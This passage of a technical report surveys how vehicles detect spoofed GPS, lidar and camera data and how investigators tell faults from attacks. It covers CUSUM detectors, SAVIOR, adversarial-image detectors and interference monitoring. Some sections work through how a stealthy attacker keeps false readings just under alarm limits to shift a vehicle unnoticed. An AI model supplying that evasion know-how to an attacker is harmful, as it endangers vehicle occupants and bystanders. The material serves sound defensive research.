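| RAIM | A single faulty satellite; some mixtures of real and false signals | A full set of false signals that agree | At least one spare satellite in view |
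| Motion sensors | Jumps and fast drifts | Drifts slower than the sensors' own | Low if the vehicle already has good sensors |
| OSNMA | Forged or altered navigation data | Quick replays; older ones if the clock is wrong | Often only software, plus a trusted clock |
| Signal authentication | Forged ranging codes | Delayed copies of the whole signal | Storage and new software or hardware; not yet in service |

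### What aircraft, ships and cars carry

Airliners have RAIM, and several of their systems compare GPS with other sensors. Murphy notes that these comparisons were designed for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified". Other onboard systems do little or no checking, and many aircraft functions accept GPS date and time without checking them.

Boeing has installed monitoring software on 886 of its 777s and 787s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 30% of their 305,510 flights showed symptoms of interference. Most of the affected flights only lost GPS, but 19% had position errors and 9% had the wrong date or time. The symptoms cleared before landing on 92% of affected flights, but wrong dates and times cleared on only 77% of the flights that had them. These figures measure how often receivers recovered, not how often they detected the false signals.

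In February 2025 a Honeywell engineer said that better detection in aircraft receivers was "years away" (Carey, 2025, *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’*). The timetable in *Terms of Reference* (RTCA, 2026) supports that view. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, expects to publish two standards in June 2027, one for receivers with OSNMA and protection against spoofing and one for simple signal-blocking antennas. A standard for inertial systems that can detect spoofing and warn other equipment is due in September 2028, and one for more capable antennas in March 2030. Manufacturers will then have to build and certify the equipment. Meanwhile, Boeing is working on updates to existing receivers and terrain warning systems.

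Romania is among the first countries to require Galileo authentication at sea, but only in new patrol vessels. Since December 2025, the EU has required it in the tachographs of newly registered trucks and buses, which record drivers' hours for inspectors and do not steer the vehicle. Receivers with OSNMA are available for cars, but the EU rule does not cover cars. Phones, which many drivers use for navigation, offer little protection. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes test cases from Jammertest 2024, and spoofing deceived smartphone location services in most of them.

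## How can a vehicle detect that its other sensors are being deceived?

The light that reaches a camera and the rotation that a gyroscope measures cannot be authenticated the way satellite signals can, so a vehicle has to check those sensors by comparing each reading with something else, such as its own prediction, the laws of motion, another sensor or readings from the previous few seconds. An attacker who knows which comparison the vehicle makes can try to keep the false readings just within its limits. The value of a check therefore depends on how much it limits the harm an attacker can do unnoticed.

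### Thresholds and running sums

The simplest check raises an alarm whenever the residual, the difference between a reading and the prediction, exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose a vehicle gets one position reading a second, ordinary noise gives the residual a standard deviation of about 1 metre, and the alarm limit is 3 metres. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, about one genuine reading in 370 exceeds the limit, causing a false alarm roughly every six minutes. Raising the limit to 4 metres cuts this to about one every four hours, but it also lets an attacker introduce larger errors without setting off the alarm.

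An attacker who keeps the false reading 2.5 metres ahead of the prediction never triggers the alarm. At each update the filter moves its estimate by 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 metres, and the attacker moves the false reading forward by the same amount. The residual therefore stays at 2.5 metres, whereas with the constant 4-metre error in the first section it shrank as the estimate caught up. After a minute the estimate is wrong by 15 metres, enough to take a car off the road.

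A running sum catches this because it adds up small discrepancies. The usual version is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

new sum = old sum + size of residual − b (or zero, if the result is negative)

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit, τ. The constant b allows for ordinary noise. Suppose b is 1.5 metres and τ is 10 metres. Without an attack, residuals average about 0.8 metres, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. A residual held at 2.5 metres adds 1 metre per update, and the alarm sounds after about ten seconds, when the estimate is off by 2.5 metres.

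An attacker who knows b can instead hold the residual at 1.5 metres, which adds nothing to the sum. The estimate then drifts by 0.15 metres a second, or 9 metres a minute, for as long as the attack lasts. The attacker can also use up the 10-metre limit once, which moves the estimate by a further 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre.

| Test | False alarms from noise alone | Largest unnoticed shift in the first minute |
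|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 3 metres | One every 6 minutes | 18 metres |
| Fixed limit of 4 metres | One every 4 hours | 24 metres |
| Running sum, b = 1.5 and τ = 10 | Practically none | 10 metres |

These shifts are worst cases, because they assume an attacker who knows the vehicle's prediction and controls the reading exactly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that GPS spoofing is often accurate only to within metres. With a random error of 1 metre, an attacker aiming for a residual of 2.5 metres would exceed the 3-metre limit almost a third of the time, so they would have to aim lower.

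Engineers can tighten the running sum by reducing b, but not below 0.8 metres, or the sum would climb even without an attack. They can tighten it further by keeping the signs of the residuals, so that random errors cancel out. The limit then comes from steady errors that no attacker caused, such as those of a badly calibrated sensor. An attacker can also give false readings the same statistical pattern as ordinary noise, as Bulusu (2025) points out in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, so looking for unusual noise may not help.

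### Models of the vehicle's physics

The more accurate the prediction, the smaller the residuals when no sensor is being deceived, and the tighter the limits can be. Predictions can be improved by using what Akowuah and Kong call a physical invariant, a property that a system always has because it obeys the laws of physics. For example, a drone that tilts by 10 degrees while holding its height must accelerate sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, it should be moving at about 3.5 metres per second after two seconds. If the motion sensors report that tilt while GPS shows the drone standing still, at least one of them is wrong. The model can also use the commands sent to the motors, which someone outside the vehicle normally cannot change.

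In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this principle. The same form of equations describes all four-rotor drones, with different numbers for weight, shape and control settings. The team sent each vehicle on test missions, fitted the numbers to the recordings, and added the detector to the vehicle's control program. In every cycle, the detector predicts a quantity such as the drone's tilt and adds the difference between the predicted and measured values to a total. It raises an alarm if the total passes a limit, and resets the total at the end of each time window so that brief disturbances such as gusts do not accumulate.

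On 11 drones and ground rovers, the method detected false sensor data, falsified motor commands and corrupted control settings, and raised no false alarms in normal operation. It required less than 2.3% extra computation.

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) changed Choi's method in two ways. It replaced the linear model, which only approximates how a drone moves, with the full nonlinear equations of flight. It also replaced the time window with CUSUM, because a total that is regularly reset to zero can miss a weak, persistent attack. On a drone, SAVIOR detected almost every attack with a false alarm rate below 2%. Choi's method had a false alarm rate of about 40% when made sensitive enough to do the same.

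That 40% is compatible with Choi's result of no false alarms, because any such detector can avoid false alarms if its limit is high enough, though it will then miss weaker attacks. Quinonez and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves and chose the three-second window for the older method.

SAVIOR was also fast, raising an alarm 0.2 seconds after a false GPS position appeared. On a model car that used a camera to follow a line, SAVIOR took 0.1 seconds to detect images that shifted the line by half a metre. In all these tests, the team inserted the false data in software.

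These attacks made no attempt to avoid the detector. The team then calculated the most damaging attack that would stay below the alarm limit. At each step the attacker chooses

residual = τ + b − current sum

This attack raises the running sum directly to its limit and then holds it there. When the equivalent attack on the older detector altered the drone's height readings for 20 seconds, the drone crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, the height changed slowly, and the drone recovered when the attack ended. A longer attack might have done more damage, because a running sum still allows a slow drift.

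A stealthy attack is designed to avoid detection, so its detection rate is zero and cannot show which detector is better. Quinonez and colleagues instead measured how far an attacker could push the drone in 35 seconds without triggering an alarm, and plotted that against the average time between false alarms. SAVIOR allowed much smaller deviations than the older method. However, in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) tested detectors of this general kind and found that they missed stealthy attacks that could take a vehicle far from its target or crash it.

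Wind can make these models report an attack when there is none. In simulation, a sudden gust made SAVIOR raise false alarms because its equations left out the wind that the autopilot was correcting for. Adding a wind sensor reduced the problem. The method also needs at least one sensor or motor command that the attacker has not falsified, because an attacker who falsified all of them could make the data consistent with the physics.

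### Secret signals

Recorded data can also pass a physics check, because the recorded movement really happened. An attacker might record a sensor's readings during a quiet stretch of flight and play them back later, when the vehicle is moving differently.

A vehicle can detect a replayed recording of old sensor data by adding small random movements to its own controls. For example, a drone could tilt very slightly left or right each second, following a secret random sequence. A recording would contain an earlier sequence instead of the current one. After 20 tilts, the chance that the two sequences match is about one in a million.

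Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a secret signal does not help against the strongest attacker. In a linear system, the output is the response to the secret signal plus the effect of the attack. An attacker who adds a false drift to the genuine readings, instead of replacing them, therefore leaves the response to the secret signal intact. If the drift looks like a movement the system could have made by itself, no detector can tell it from a real one, whatever the secret signal is.

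The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power, and its examples are power grids and water networks. Real attackers on vehicles are weaker. A GPS spoofer would have to track the vehicle's tiny secret movements from outside and copy them into the false signal almost at once. The proof rules out a guarantee, but a secret signal may still make an attack much harder.

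Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so a vehicle can add a secret pattern to those signals instead of to its steering. The random timing and pulse fingerprints described earlier do this, as does a radar tone that changes frequency unpredictably. Ordinary cameras and gyroscopes send nothing out, so they cannot use this method.

### Agreement between sensors, over time and within a scene

If two speed sensors disagree, a vehicle can detect that one is wrong, but it needs a third to identify which. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a more general rule. If an attacker can falsify k measurements without the system being able to identify which ones, then some set of at most 2k measurements can be falsified without being detected. With two speed sensors, an attacker can falsify both undetected, so the system cannot identify a single false one. With three, the attacker would have to falsify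 all of them to avoid detection, so the system can identify one false sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that some flight controllers, such as the Pixhawk, already carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies.

Many attackers cannot control false data precisely or sustain it from one frame to the next, so a vehicle can look for the resulting inconsistencies. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and a ghost car's distance jumps back and forth by 1.5 metres between scans. A real car would have to travel at 15 metres a second and reverse direction at every scan to move like that. Camera software can also flag an object that flickers in and out of view or does not belong in its surroundings.

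Shadows provide another check on lidar. A solid car blocks the laser, so there should be no points directly behind it. A fake car made of a few scattered points leaves gaps through which the lidar still measures the road beyond. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that its strongest defence, SVF, cut the average success rate of spoofing to around 2.3%, though the same team designed both the attack and the defence. Spoofing equipment has also improved since then, and an attacker who can place thousands of points can fill in many of those gaps.

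Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that consistency checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare. But attackers can adapt to these checks. In a method called SLAP, the attacker projects a pattern in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. A strict check would also cause false alarms, because real pedestrians disappear behind parked vans and real cars brake suddenly. A vehicle could compare its data with data from nearby vehicles, if the radio link works and the other vehicles send truthful data.

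A machine can also move to get a better view. A patch that misleads the software from one angle may fail from another, while the real object remains recognisable. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), one model combines successive camera images into a single estimate of the scene, and a second learns by trial and error where to move the camera next to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The paper reports a 95% reduction in attack success across tasks that include face recognition and object detection for driving. It also reports that the method resists attacks it was not trained on and attacks designed against it. Moving the camera is easier for a drone or an indoor robot than for a car in traffic, which has to stay in its lane and may have less than a second to decide.

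### Detectors of adversarial images

Checking the camera does not reveal an adversarial pattern, so researchers have tried to build detectors that examine each image and reject adversarial ones. This seemed easier than making the model label those images correctly.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of altered images from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, and others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness. The experiments used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object).

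Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. The original tests had mostly used weak attacks. All ten failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a classifier trained with an extra label, "adversarial", alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack didn't account for the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran their usual attack on the new classifier, treating "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than without the detector. On the photographs, the detector caught 70% of altered images with a false alarm rate of 40%, even before the attacker adapted.

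Another detector compared the network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images. On the photographs, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more similar to the training images than the originals did. The detector was based on the assumption that they would be less similar, which was wrong.

The best detector ran the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time (a technique called dropout), and rejected images for which the answers varied. It caught 95% of altered photographs from an attacker who did not know about it, and still caught 60% from the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had to be about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

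An attacker can sometimes fool a detector without access to it. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute detector on different images and designed attacks against it. On images of digits, 90% of those attacks also fooled the real dropout detector.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) found a more fundamental reason than poor design for the failure of these ten detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he proved that anyone with a detector that works for changes up to a size ε could use it to build a classifier that works for changes up to ε/2.

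Here a detector "works" on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. The classifier handles an image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2 as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

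The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label must be correct.

The search makes this classifier too slow to use in a car. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to 4 brightness levels in either direction, each has 9 possible values, so there are 9 to the power of 3,072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

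Tramèr's construction is still useful for judging whether a claim about a detector is plausible. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits the robustness of classifiers more than computing power does. A very strong detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification that its developers had not noticed. For example, the published figures for one detector imply at least 80% accuracy for changes of up to 26 levels out of 255. The construction would turn that detector into a classifier with at least 80% accuracy for changes of up to 13 levels, while the best classifier Tramèr compared it with reached 44%.

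He applied this comparison to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy closely match the theory's predictions. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and a separate detector had 37% for changes of up to 8. The theory also works in the other direction, turning a classifier into a slow detector with twice the range. Detection is therefore somewhat easier than classification, but it can handle changes only about twice as large.

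Tramèr's result does not rule out a fast, reliable detector for vehicles, because the classifier built from it could still be too slow to use. Nobody has found an efficient way to turn such a detector into a classifier, and Tramèr thinks this method is unlikely to yield one.

The proof also does not cover adversarial patches, which many physical attacks use. It assumes that two small changes of the same size combine into a change at most twice that size. But a single patch covering two small patches in the left and right corners of an image would have to stretch across the image, making it more than twice the size of either. Whether patches are easier to detect than to classify correctly remains an open question.

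### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector's record against attackers who don't try to evade it is weak evidence of its security. Developers therefore have to give the tester the detector's design and limits, and let the tester try again after a failed attack.

Carlini and Wagner also ask developers to use the strongest known attacks and more than one set of images, to publish their code, and to report false alarms alongside detections. They suggest stating how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. A vehicle would need a much lower false-alarm rate, because its cameras take many frames a second.

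## Why is it hard to tell a fault from an attack?

A detector can show that a reading is wrong without showing why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a GPS position is wrong, for example, the operator may need to fix a loose antenna cable or find an attacker's transmitter nearby. Faults and attacks are hard to tell apart because they can produce identical data, attacks are usually so rare that most alarms have innocent causes, and an attacker can imitate a fault.

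### One set of data, two possible causes

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, worked out a case in which a machine's own measurements can separate the two. Their attacker falsifies the commands that a controller sends to motors or valves. Each motor acts on the machine in a fixed way, so the attacker can push it only in certain directions. A broken part also pushes it in particular directions, which engineers can work out in advance by listing how each part might fail. A filter compares the machine's measured behaviour with its expected behaviour and estimates the unexplained push. A score then compares that push with both sets of directions:

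score = distance from the attack directions − distance from the fault directions

A positive score indicates a fault and a negative score an attack.

The simulated machine in the paper has two measured quantities. The attack changes them in the ratio 3 to 2 and the fault changes them in the ratio 2 to 5. On a graph, each ratio is a straight line through zero, and the distance from an anomaly (p, q) to the line through (a, b) is

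|p × b − q × a| / √(a² + b²)

An anomaly of (2, 5) lies exactly on the fault line and at a distance of |2 × 2 − 5 × 3| / √13 = 3.05 from the attack line, so it scores +3.05. The table lists the scores of four more anomalies, calculated with the same formula.

| Anomaly | Distance from attack line | Distance from fault line | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
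| (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| (4, 5) | 1.94 | 1.86 | +0.08 | Fault |
| (4, 4.8) | 1.78 | 1.93 | −0.16 | Attack |
| (3, 1) | 0.83 | 2.41 | −1.58 | Attack |

Roy and Dey tried the method on one simulated fault and one simulated attack, and it classified both correctly. The filter took 0.2 seconds to settle, and until then the score did not identify the fault as a fault.

The third and fourth anomalies lie almost midway between the two lines. They differ by only 0.2 in one quantity, which ordinary noise could explain, yet they get opposite verdicts. The last row shows the risk of an incomplete list of faults. If a part fails in an unforeseen way and pushes the machine along (3, 1), the score classifies it as an attack because the attack line is closer.

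The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensors, so it does not cover the attacks in this report. In a car that measures its position by GPS and its speed from its wheels, a signal that bounces off a building and adds 4 metres to the GPS position produces an anomaly of (4, 0), and so does a spoofer who adds 4 metres. The fault line and the attack line are therefore the same, so the two distances are equal and the score is zero for every anomaly.

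*Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to tell faults from attacks by observing the system from two places. The method suits a machine controlled remotely over a network, such as a drone with a ground station. One filter runs on the machine and an identical one runs at the controller. A fault alters the data before either filter receives them, so the two filters still agree. An attacker who changes messages between the machine and the controller makes the filters disagree, unless the attacker controls every communication channel. But a counterfeit GPS signal also enters before either filter, so this method would treat it as a sensor fault.

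A more general limit comes from Pasqualetti and colleagues, whose proof about secret signals appeared in the previous section. In their equations, a broken sensor and a falsified one are the same thing: an unknown term added to the reading. They show that an attack is undetectable exactly when

readings from one starting state, with the attack = readings from another starting state, with no attack

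Suppose a car's only sensors are GPS and a perfect accelerometer. A spoofer adds 10 metres to the GPS position at the start and another 2 metres every second. The readings are then identical to those of an undisturbed car that started 10 metres farther on and 2 metres per second faster, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. A wheel-speed sensor would reveal the false speed but not the constant 10-metre error. To detect that, the car would need something like a lidar map.

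If a fault and an attack change the sensor readings in the same way, any program that uses only those readings must give both the same label. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector that usually separates attacks from faults can be wrong about most of its alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm in 99% of the hours when an attack is under way and in 1% of the hours when none is. The chance that an alarm means an attack is

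(0.99 × r) / (0.99 × r + 0.01 × (1 − r))

where r is the share of hours with an attack.

If attacks occupy one hour in 10,000, then over 10,000 hours the detector will almost certainly catch the one attack but also raise about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only a 1% chance of being caused by an attack. If attacks occupy one hour in ten, the same detector will raise 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones over the same period, so an alarm has a 92% chance of being caused by an attack. An operator near a war zone should therefore usually believe the detector, while one on a quiet inland route should distrust it.

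A detector can make up for the rarity of attacks if it raises far fewer false alarms. For an alarm to mean an attack nine times out of ten on the quiet route, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one hour in 100 to about one in 90,000, or roughly one false alarm in ten years of continuous operation. Engineers would have trouble measuring a rate that low before putting the detector into service.

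### How much interference is deliberate?

It is hard to choose a realistic value for r because few people have measured it. For satellite navigation, the largest effort of its time was STRIKE3, an EU-funded project that ran for three years from February 2016. Its network covered 50 sites in 20 countries, according to the European Commission's summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. *Radio-Frequency Interference Considerations for Utility of the Galileo E6 Signal* (2023), a paper from a later monitoring project, puts STRIKE3's total at more than 450,000 events.

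Dana Goward writes in GPS World's *One GPS Mystery Solved, Another Remains* that a two-year EU study, presumably STRIKE3, judged only about a tenth of the signals it detected to be intentional. The Commission's summary gives no percentage but also reports that unintentional interference was much more common.

The meaning of that tenth depends on what the project counted. A station logged an event whenever it detected a signal in the satellite band that should not have been there, even if GPS kept working. Different equipment gave very different totals because thresholds and frequency ranges varied, although a STRIKE3 (2017) presentation reports good agreement on "significant" events. electronic.se's *A survey of the existence of GPS interference in Europe* describes the project's first survey, in which an event was significant if it lasted more than a second on one type of equipment or if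 the other type flagged it as high priority.

STRIKE3 inferred intent mainly from the shape of the signal. Many jammers sold online transmit a chirp, a tone that sweeps rapidly across the band, so the survey treated chirps as probably intentional. The researchers thought most broadband noise was an accidental by-product of generators and other equipment. Some chirps were too weak for the software to recognise, so the survey probably undercounted jammers.

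The share also varied by location. At eight airports monitored for 30 days each, the project logged almost 21,000 events and judged 1,141 of them (about 5%) deliberate, according to RNT Foundation's *8 Airports + 30 Days = 4,243 GPS Denial Events* (2018). At an office building in a busy city centre, 643 of more than 3,000 events in two months (about a fifth) were chirps.

An event's severity was a poor guide to intent. According to the title of the foundation's article, 4,243 of the airport events denied service. Even if all 1,141 deliberate events were among them, about 73% of the denials came from interference that the project did not judge deliberate. "Denial" is probably used loosely here, since the Commission's summary mentions only "many hundreds" of complete losses of position across the whole network.

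The one-tenth figure is also a share of signals, while the calculation above requires a share of time. The airport figures imply about five deliberate events per airport per day. If each lasted a minute, deliberate interference would be present about 0.3% of the time, and an alarm from the detector described above would be correct about one time in four.

Deliberate interference is not always meant to harm a vehicle. Goward's examples include truck drivers evading their employers' trackers and ministers trying to stop parishioners from texting during sermons. The survey's category of intentional threats includes both malicious interference and interference that affects others only incidentally.

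These figures predate the recent growth in military jamming and spoofing. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from the University of Texas's Radionavigation Laboratory, cites a report by six European countries that counted almost 123,000 affected flights, with much of the interference in Russian airspace. An analyst who applied STRIKE3's one-in-ten figure there would dismiss far too many attacks.

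### Innocent signals that look deliberate

*Initial Findings from the STRIKE3 GNSS Interference Monitoring Network* (Dumville, 2018) sets out four rules for confirming that an unusual signal comes from a jammer. The signal should have a clear structure. Its power should rise and fall as if a jammer were driving past. It should appear more than once, which rules out one-off signals, and at more than one site, which suggests a product people can buy.

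Ordinary equipment can satisfy several of these rules. In Trondheim, Norway, a later monitoring network kept detecting the same strong signal at more than one station. The communications authority traced it to at least three home Wi-Fi routers, all the same legal model. A defect made them leak energy at half their normal frequency, strongly enough to reach stations hundreds of metres away. The signal kept appearing at several sites because the faulty product, like a jammer, was on general sale.

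A satellite seems to have come even closer to meeting all four rules. In 2021, stations hundreds of kilometres apart picked up the same powerful chirps within minutes. The researchers compared several such events and found that one satellite, ALOS-2, which carries an imaging radar, had been overhead each time. The signal was structured, its source was moving, and it appeared repeatedly and at many sites, but nobody was trying to disrupt navigation. STRIKE3 monitored the main GPS band, and both the routers and the radar affected frequencies outside it, so these cases do not show that STRIKE3 misjudged such signals.

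Some signals may be both faults and deliberate interference. STRIKE3's researchers found many steady tones near the GPS frequency but not exactly on it, which made no sense for a jammer. One theory, reported in RNT Foundation's *Europe Finding Lots of GPS Jammers, Even More “Interference”* (2018), is that these came from broken jammers stuck on one frequency. If so, the owners meant to block GPS, but a defect determined what the jammers transmitted.

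### Cameras and emergency lights

Image-recognition software can fail without any defect because a scene differs from its training data. Feldman, Shams and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu, found a case that closely resembles an attack. Glare from a parked emergency vehicle's flashing lights changes the vehicle's appearance from one frame to the next, so the detector's confidence that the vehicle is a car rises and falls.

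A detector reports an object only when its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a parked police car normally scores 0.8. If the flashing lights make the score swing between 0.3 and 0.9, the car repeatedly disappears from the software's list of objects and comes back. A driver-assistance system that checks the list while the car is missing may not brake.

The researchers saw the effect in several commercial driver-assistance systems and in four widely used object detectors. It was worse in the dark and varied with the flash pattern and camera settings. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved in the study, called the research sound, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*.

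It is less clear whether this has caused crashes. Teslas on Autopilot hit 16 stationary emergency vehicles over four years, and the researchers suspected a connection. But Manufacturing Business Technology's *Emergency vehicle lights are giving driverless cars digital seizures* points out that they tested add-on collision-warning cameras, not Teslas. The US road safety regulator told reporters only that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

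An investigator with only the detector's output would see an object that flickers in and out of view. Earlier sections described pulsed lamps that disrupt a camera's exposure and consistency checks that treat flickering objects as suspicious. Here a police officer caused the same symptom by switching on the car's lights to make it easier to see. The video would probably reveal the cause, as long as the system had stored it and not just the list of objects.

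Feldman's group also trained detectors to recognise vehicles with flashing lights, and reports that this improved accuracy. Such training removes one innocent explanation for a flickering object, but others will remain because nobody can list every scene that might confuse a model.

### Attacks that look like faults

Roy and Dey call an attack "fault-mimicking" if it pushes the machine exactly as some fault would. In their two-line example, the attacker cannot reproduce the fault (2, 5). The closest point on the attack line is (3.69, 2.46), which scores −2.51. An attacker who also controlled a second motor that pushes in a different direction could combine the two to produce any anomaly on the graph, including (2, 5).

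Someone who deceives a sensor often has this freedom from the start. The faulty accelerometer from the first section has a small constant error that pushes the vehicle's predicted position further off every second. GPS stays correct, so the residual grows in the same way. If the accelerometer is perfect but a spoofer moves the GPS position away at that same accelerating rate, the residual is identical at every moment. A mechanic who sees only the residual could reasonably replace the accelerometer, and the next attack would work just as well.

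Testing the sensor afterwards can expose an attack that imitated a broken part. A faulty accelerometer will usually still give a wrong reading when the vehicle is parked, while a working one will not. A loose connection or a reflection from a passing truck is harder to rule out, because it may leave no trace. An attacker who knows which faults are common in a fleet can imitate one of them.

### What logs can add

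The readings alone may not reveal the cause, so investigators need other evidence. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, the 2026 study of small-scale energy systems, shows how computer records can supply it. The method compares three copies of the same measurement: those in the measuring device's record, the network message and the control program's log. It checks whether the value is unusual by comparing it with past normal values. It then follows the value through the program's calculations to find any point where it changes unexpectedly.

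The researchers worked through five incidents:

| Case | What had happened | What the records showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment fault | All three copies agreed on an unusual value | Fault |
| 2 | Attacker falsified network data | Device recorded 1,156,740; message and log had 1,430,308 | False data attack |
| 3 | Attacker altered the program's memory | All three copies were normal, but a value changed inside the program | Memory attack |
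| 4 | Attacker altered a calculation in memory | All three copies agreed on a somewhat unusual value, which then changed inside the program | Memory attack |
| 5 | Equipment fault, and an attacker altered the message | Device recorded 1,972,302; message and log had 1,896,739 | False data attack (wrong) |

In case 4, only the trace through the program revealed the attack. An analyst who stopped after comparing the three copies would have blamed a fault, as in case 1.

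Case 5 shows how to defeat the method. The equipment really had failed, but an attacker changed one number in the network message by about 4%. The copies no longer agreed, so the pattern changed from that of a fault to that of false data. The conclusion was partly right, because someone had altered the message, but it missed the fault that caused the failure. Roy and Dey explicitly assume that a fault and an attack never happen together.

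The study gives no accuracy rate. The researchers created the event records themselves and had no suitable collection of real incidents for comparison. A human analyst also has to choose which path through the program to follow, and then interpret the result. Missing logs or noisy measurements could hide a pattern or produce a false one.

The method would probably classify GPS spoofing of a vehicle as a fault. The receiver would calculate a false position but pass it on and log it correctly, so all three copies would agree on an unusual value, as in case 1. The matching records would still be evidence against tampering inside the vehicle, so investigators could concentrate on the receiver and the signals reaching it.

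### What other receivers can add

Data from other receivers can help distinguish a fault from an attack. From February 2022, GPSJam.org, which maps aircraft reports of poor navigation accuracy, showed what looked like regular interference over parts of Texas and Oklahoma. It appeared only on working days, and some experts suspected stray signals from a company or government agency. Zixi Liu, a doctoral student at Stanford University, found that the reports came from military training aircraft used for aerobatics, while other aircraft nearby had good reception. According to Goward's article, Liu concluded that steep manoeuvres were making the receivers lose the satellites, which means there was probably no interfering signal.

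If every receiver in an area fails at once, the cause is more likely to be a signal from outside. But the signal may not have been sent deliberately, as the Trondheim routers show. To find out, someone has to locate the source and learn what it was for.

Several pieces of evidence can together overcome a low base rate. On the route where attacks occupy one hour in 10,000, a single alarm meant a 1% chance of an attack. If a second check with the same hit and false alarm rates also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 50%, and a third alarm from another such check would raise it to about 99%. This works only if the checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. Two GPS receivers on the same roof can pick up the same reflection from a building, so an alarm from the second adds little evidence.

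## How have investigators decided between accident and attack?

Interference with satellite navigation leaves little evidence once the transmitter is off. Investigators therefore depend on what receivers recorded at the time, and most of those records come from aircraft.

### Aircraft as interference detectors

Nearly every airliner broadcasts its GPS position about twice a second through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Each broadcast position has a quality code, the Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), which indicates how far the aircraft could be from that position. US rules require a NIC of at least 7, meaning the true position is almost certainly within 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) of the reported one. A NIC of 0 suggests the receiver has lost GPS. Public networks collect these broadcasts, so anyone can look for places where many aircraft lose accuracy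 at the same time.

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2023) describe in *GNSS Interference* how their group at Stanford University uses the codes to find a transmitter. Their software starts with a guess at the transmitter's position and power. It calculates how strong the signal would be at each aircraft, compares that with the strength implied by the aircraft's NIC, and adjusts the guess until the two agree as closely as possible. If the transmitter radiates equally in all directions, the aircraft that lose GPS lie roughly within a circle whose centre gives the transmitter's position and whose radius gives its power.

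The Earth's curvature also limits the circle. For a transmitter on the ground,

greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × √(aircraft's height in metres)

An aircraft at 11,000 metres can pick up interference from about 430 kilometres away, while one at 1,000 metres can pick it up only within about 130 kilometres.

The NIC is an indirect measure because it does not include signal strength. In laboratory tests for *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* (2025), it typically fell to between 1 and 6 when a receiver had only five satellites, and to 0 with four or fewer. A receiver can lose satellites because of jamming or because the aircraft is banking steeply. The paper's method also assumes a single stationary transmitter that is always on.

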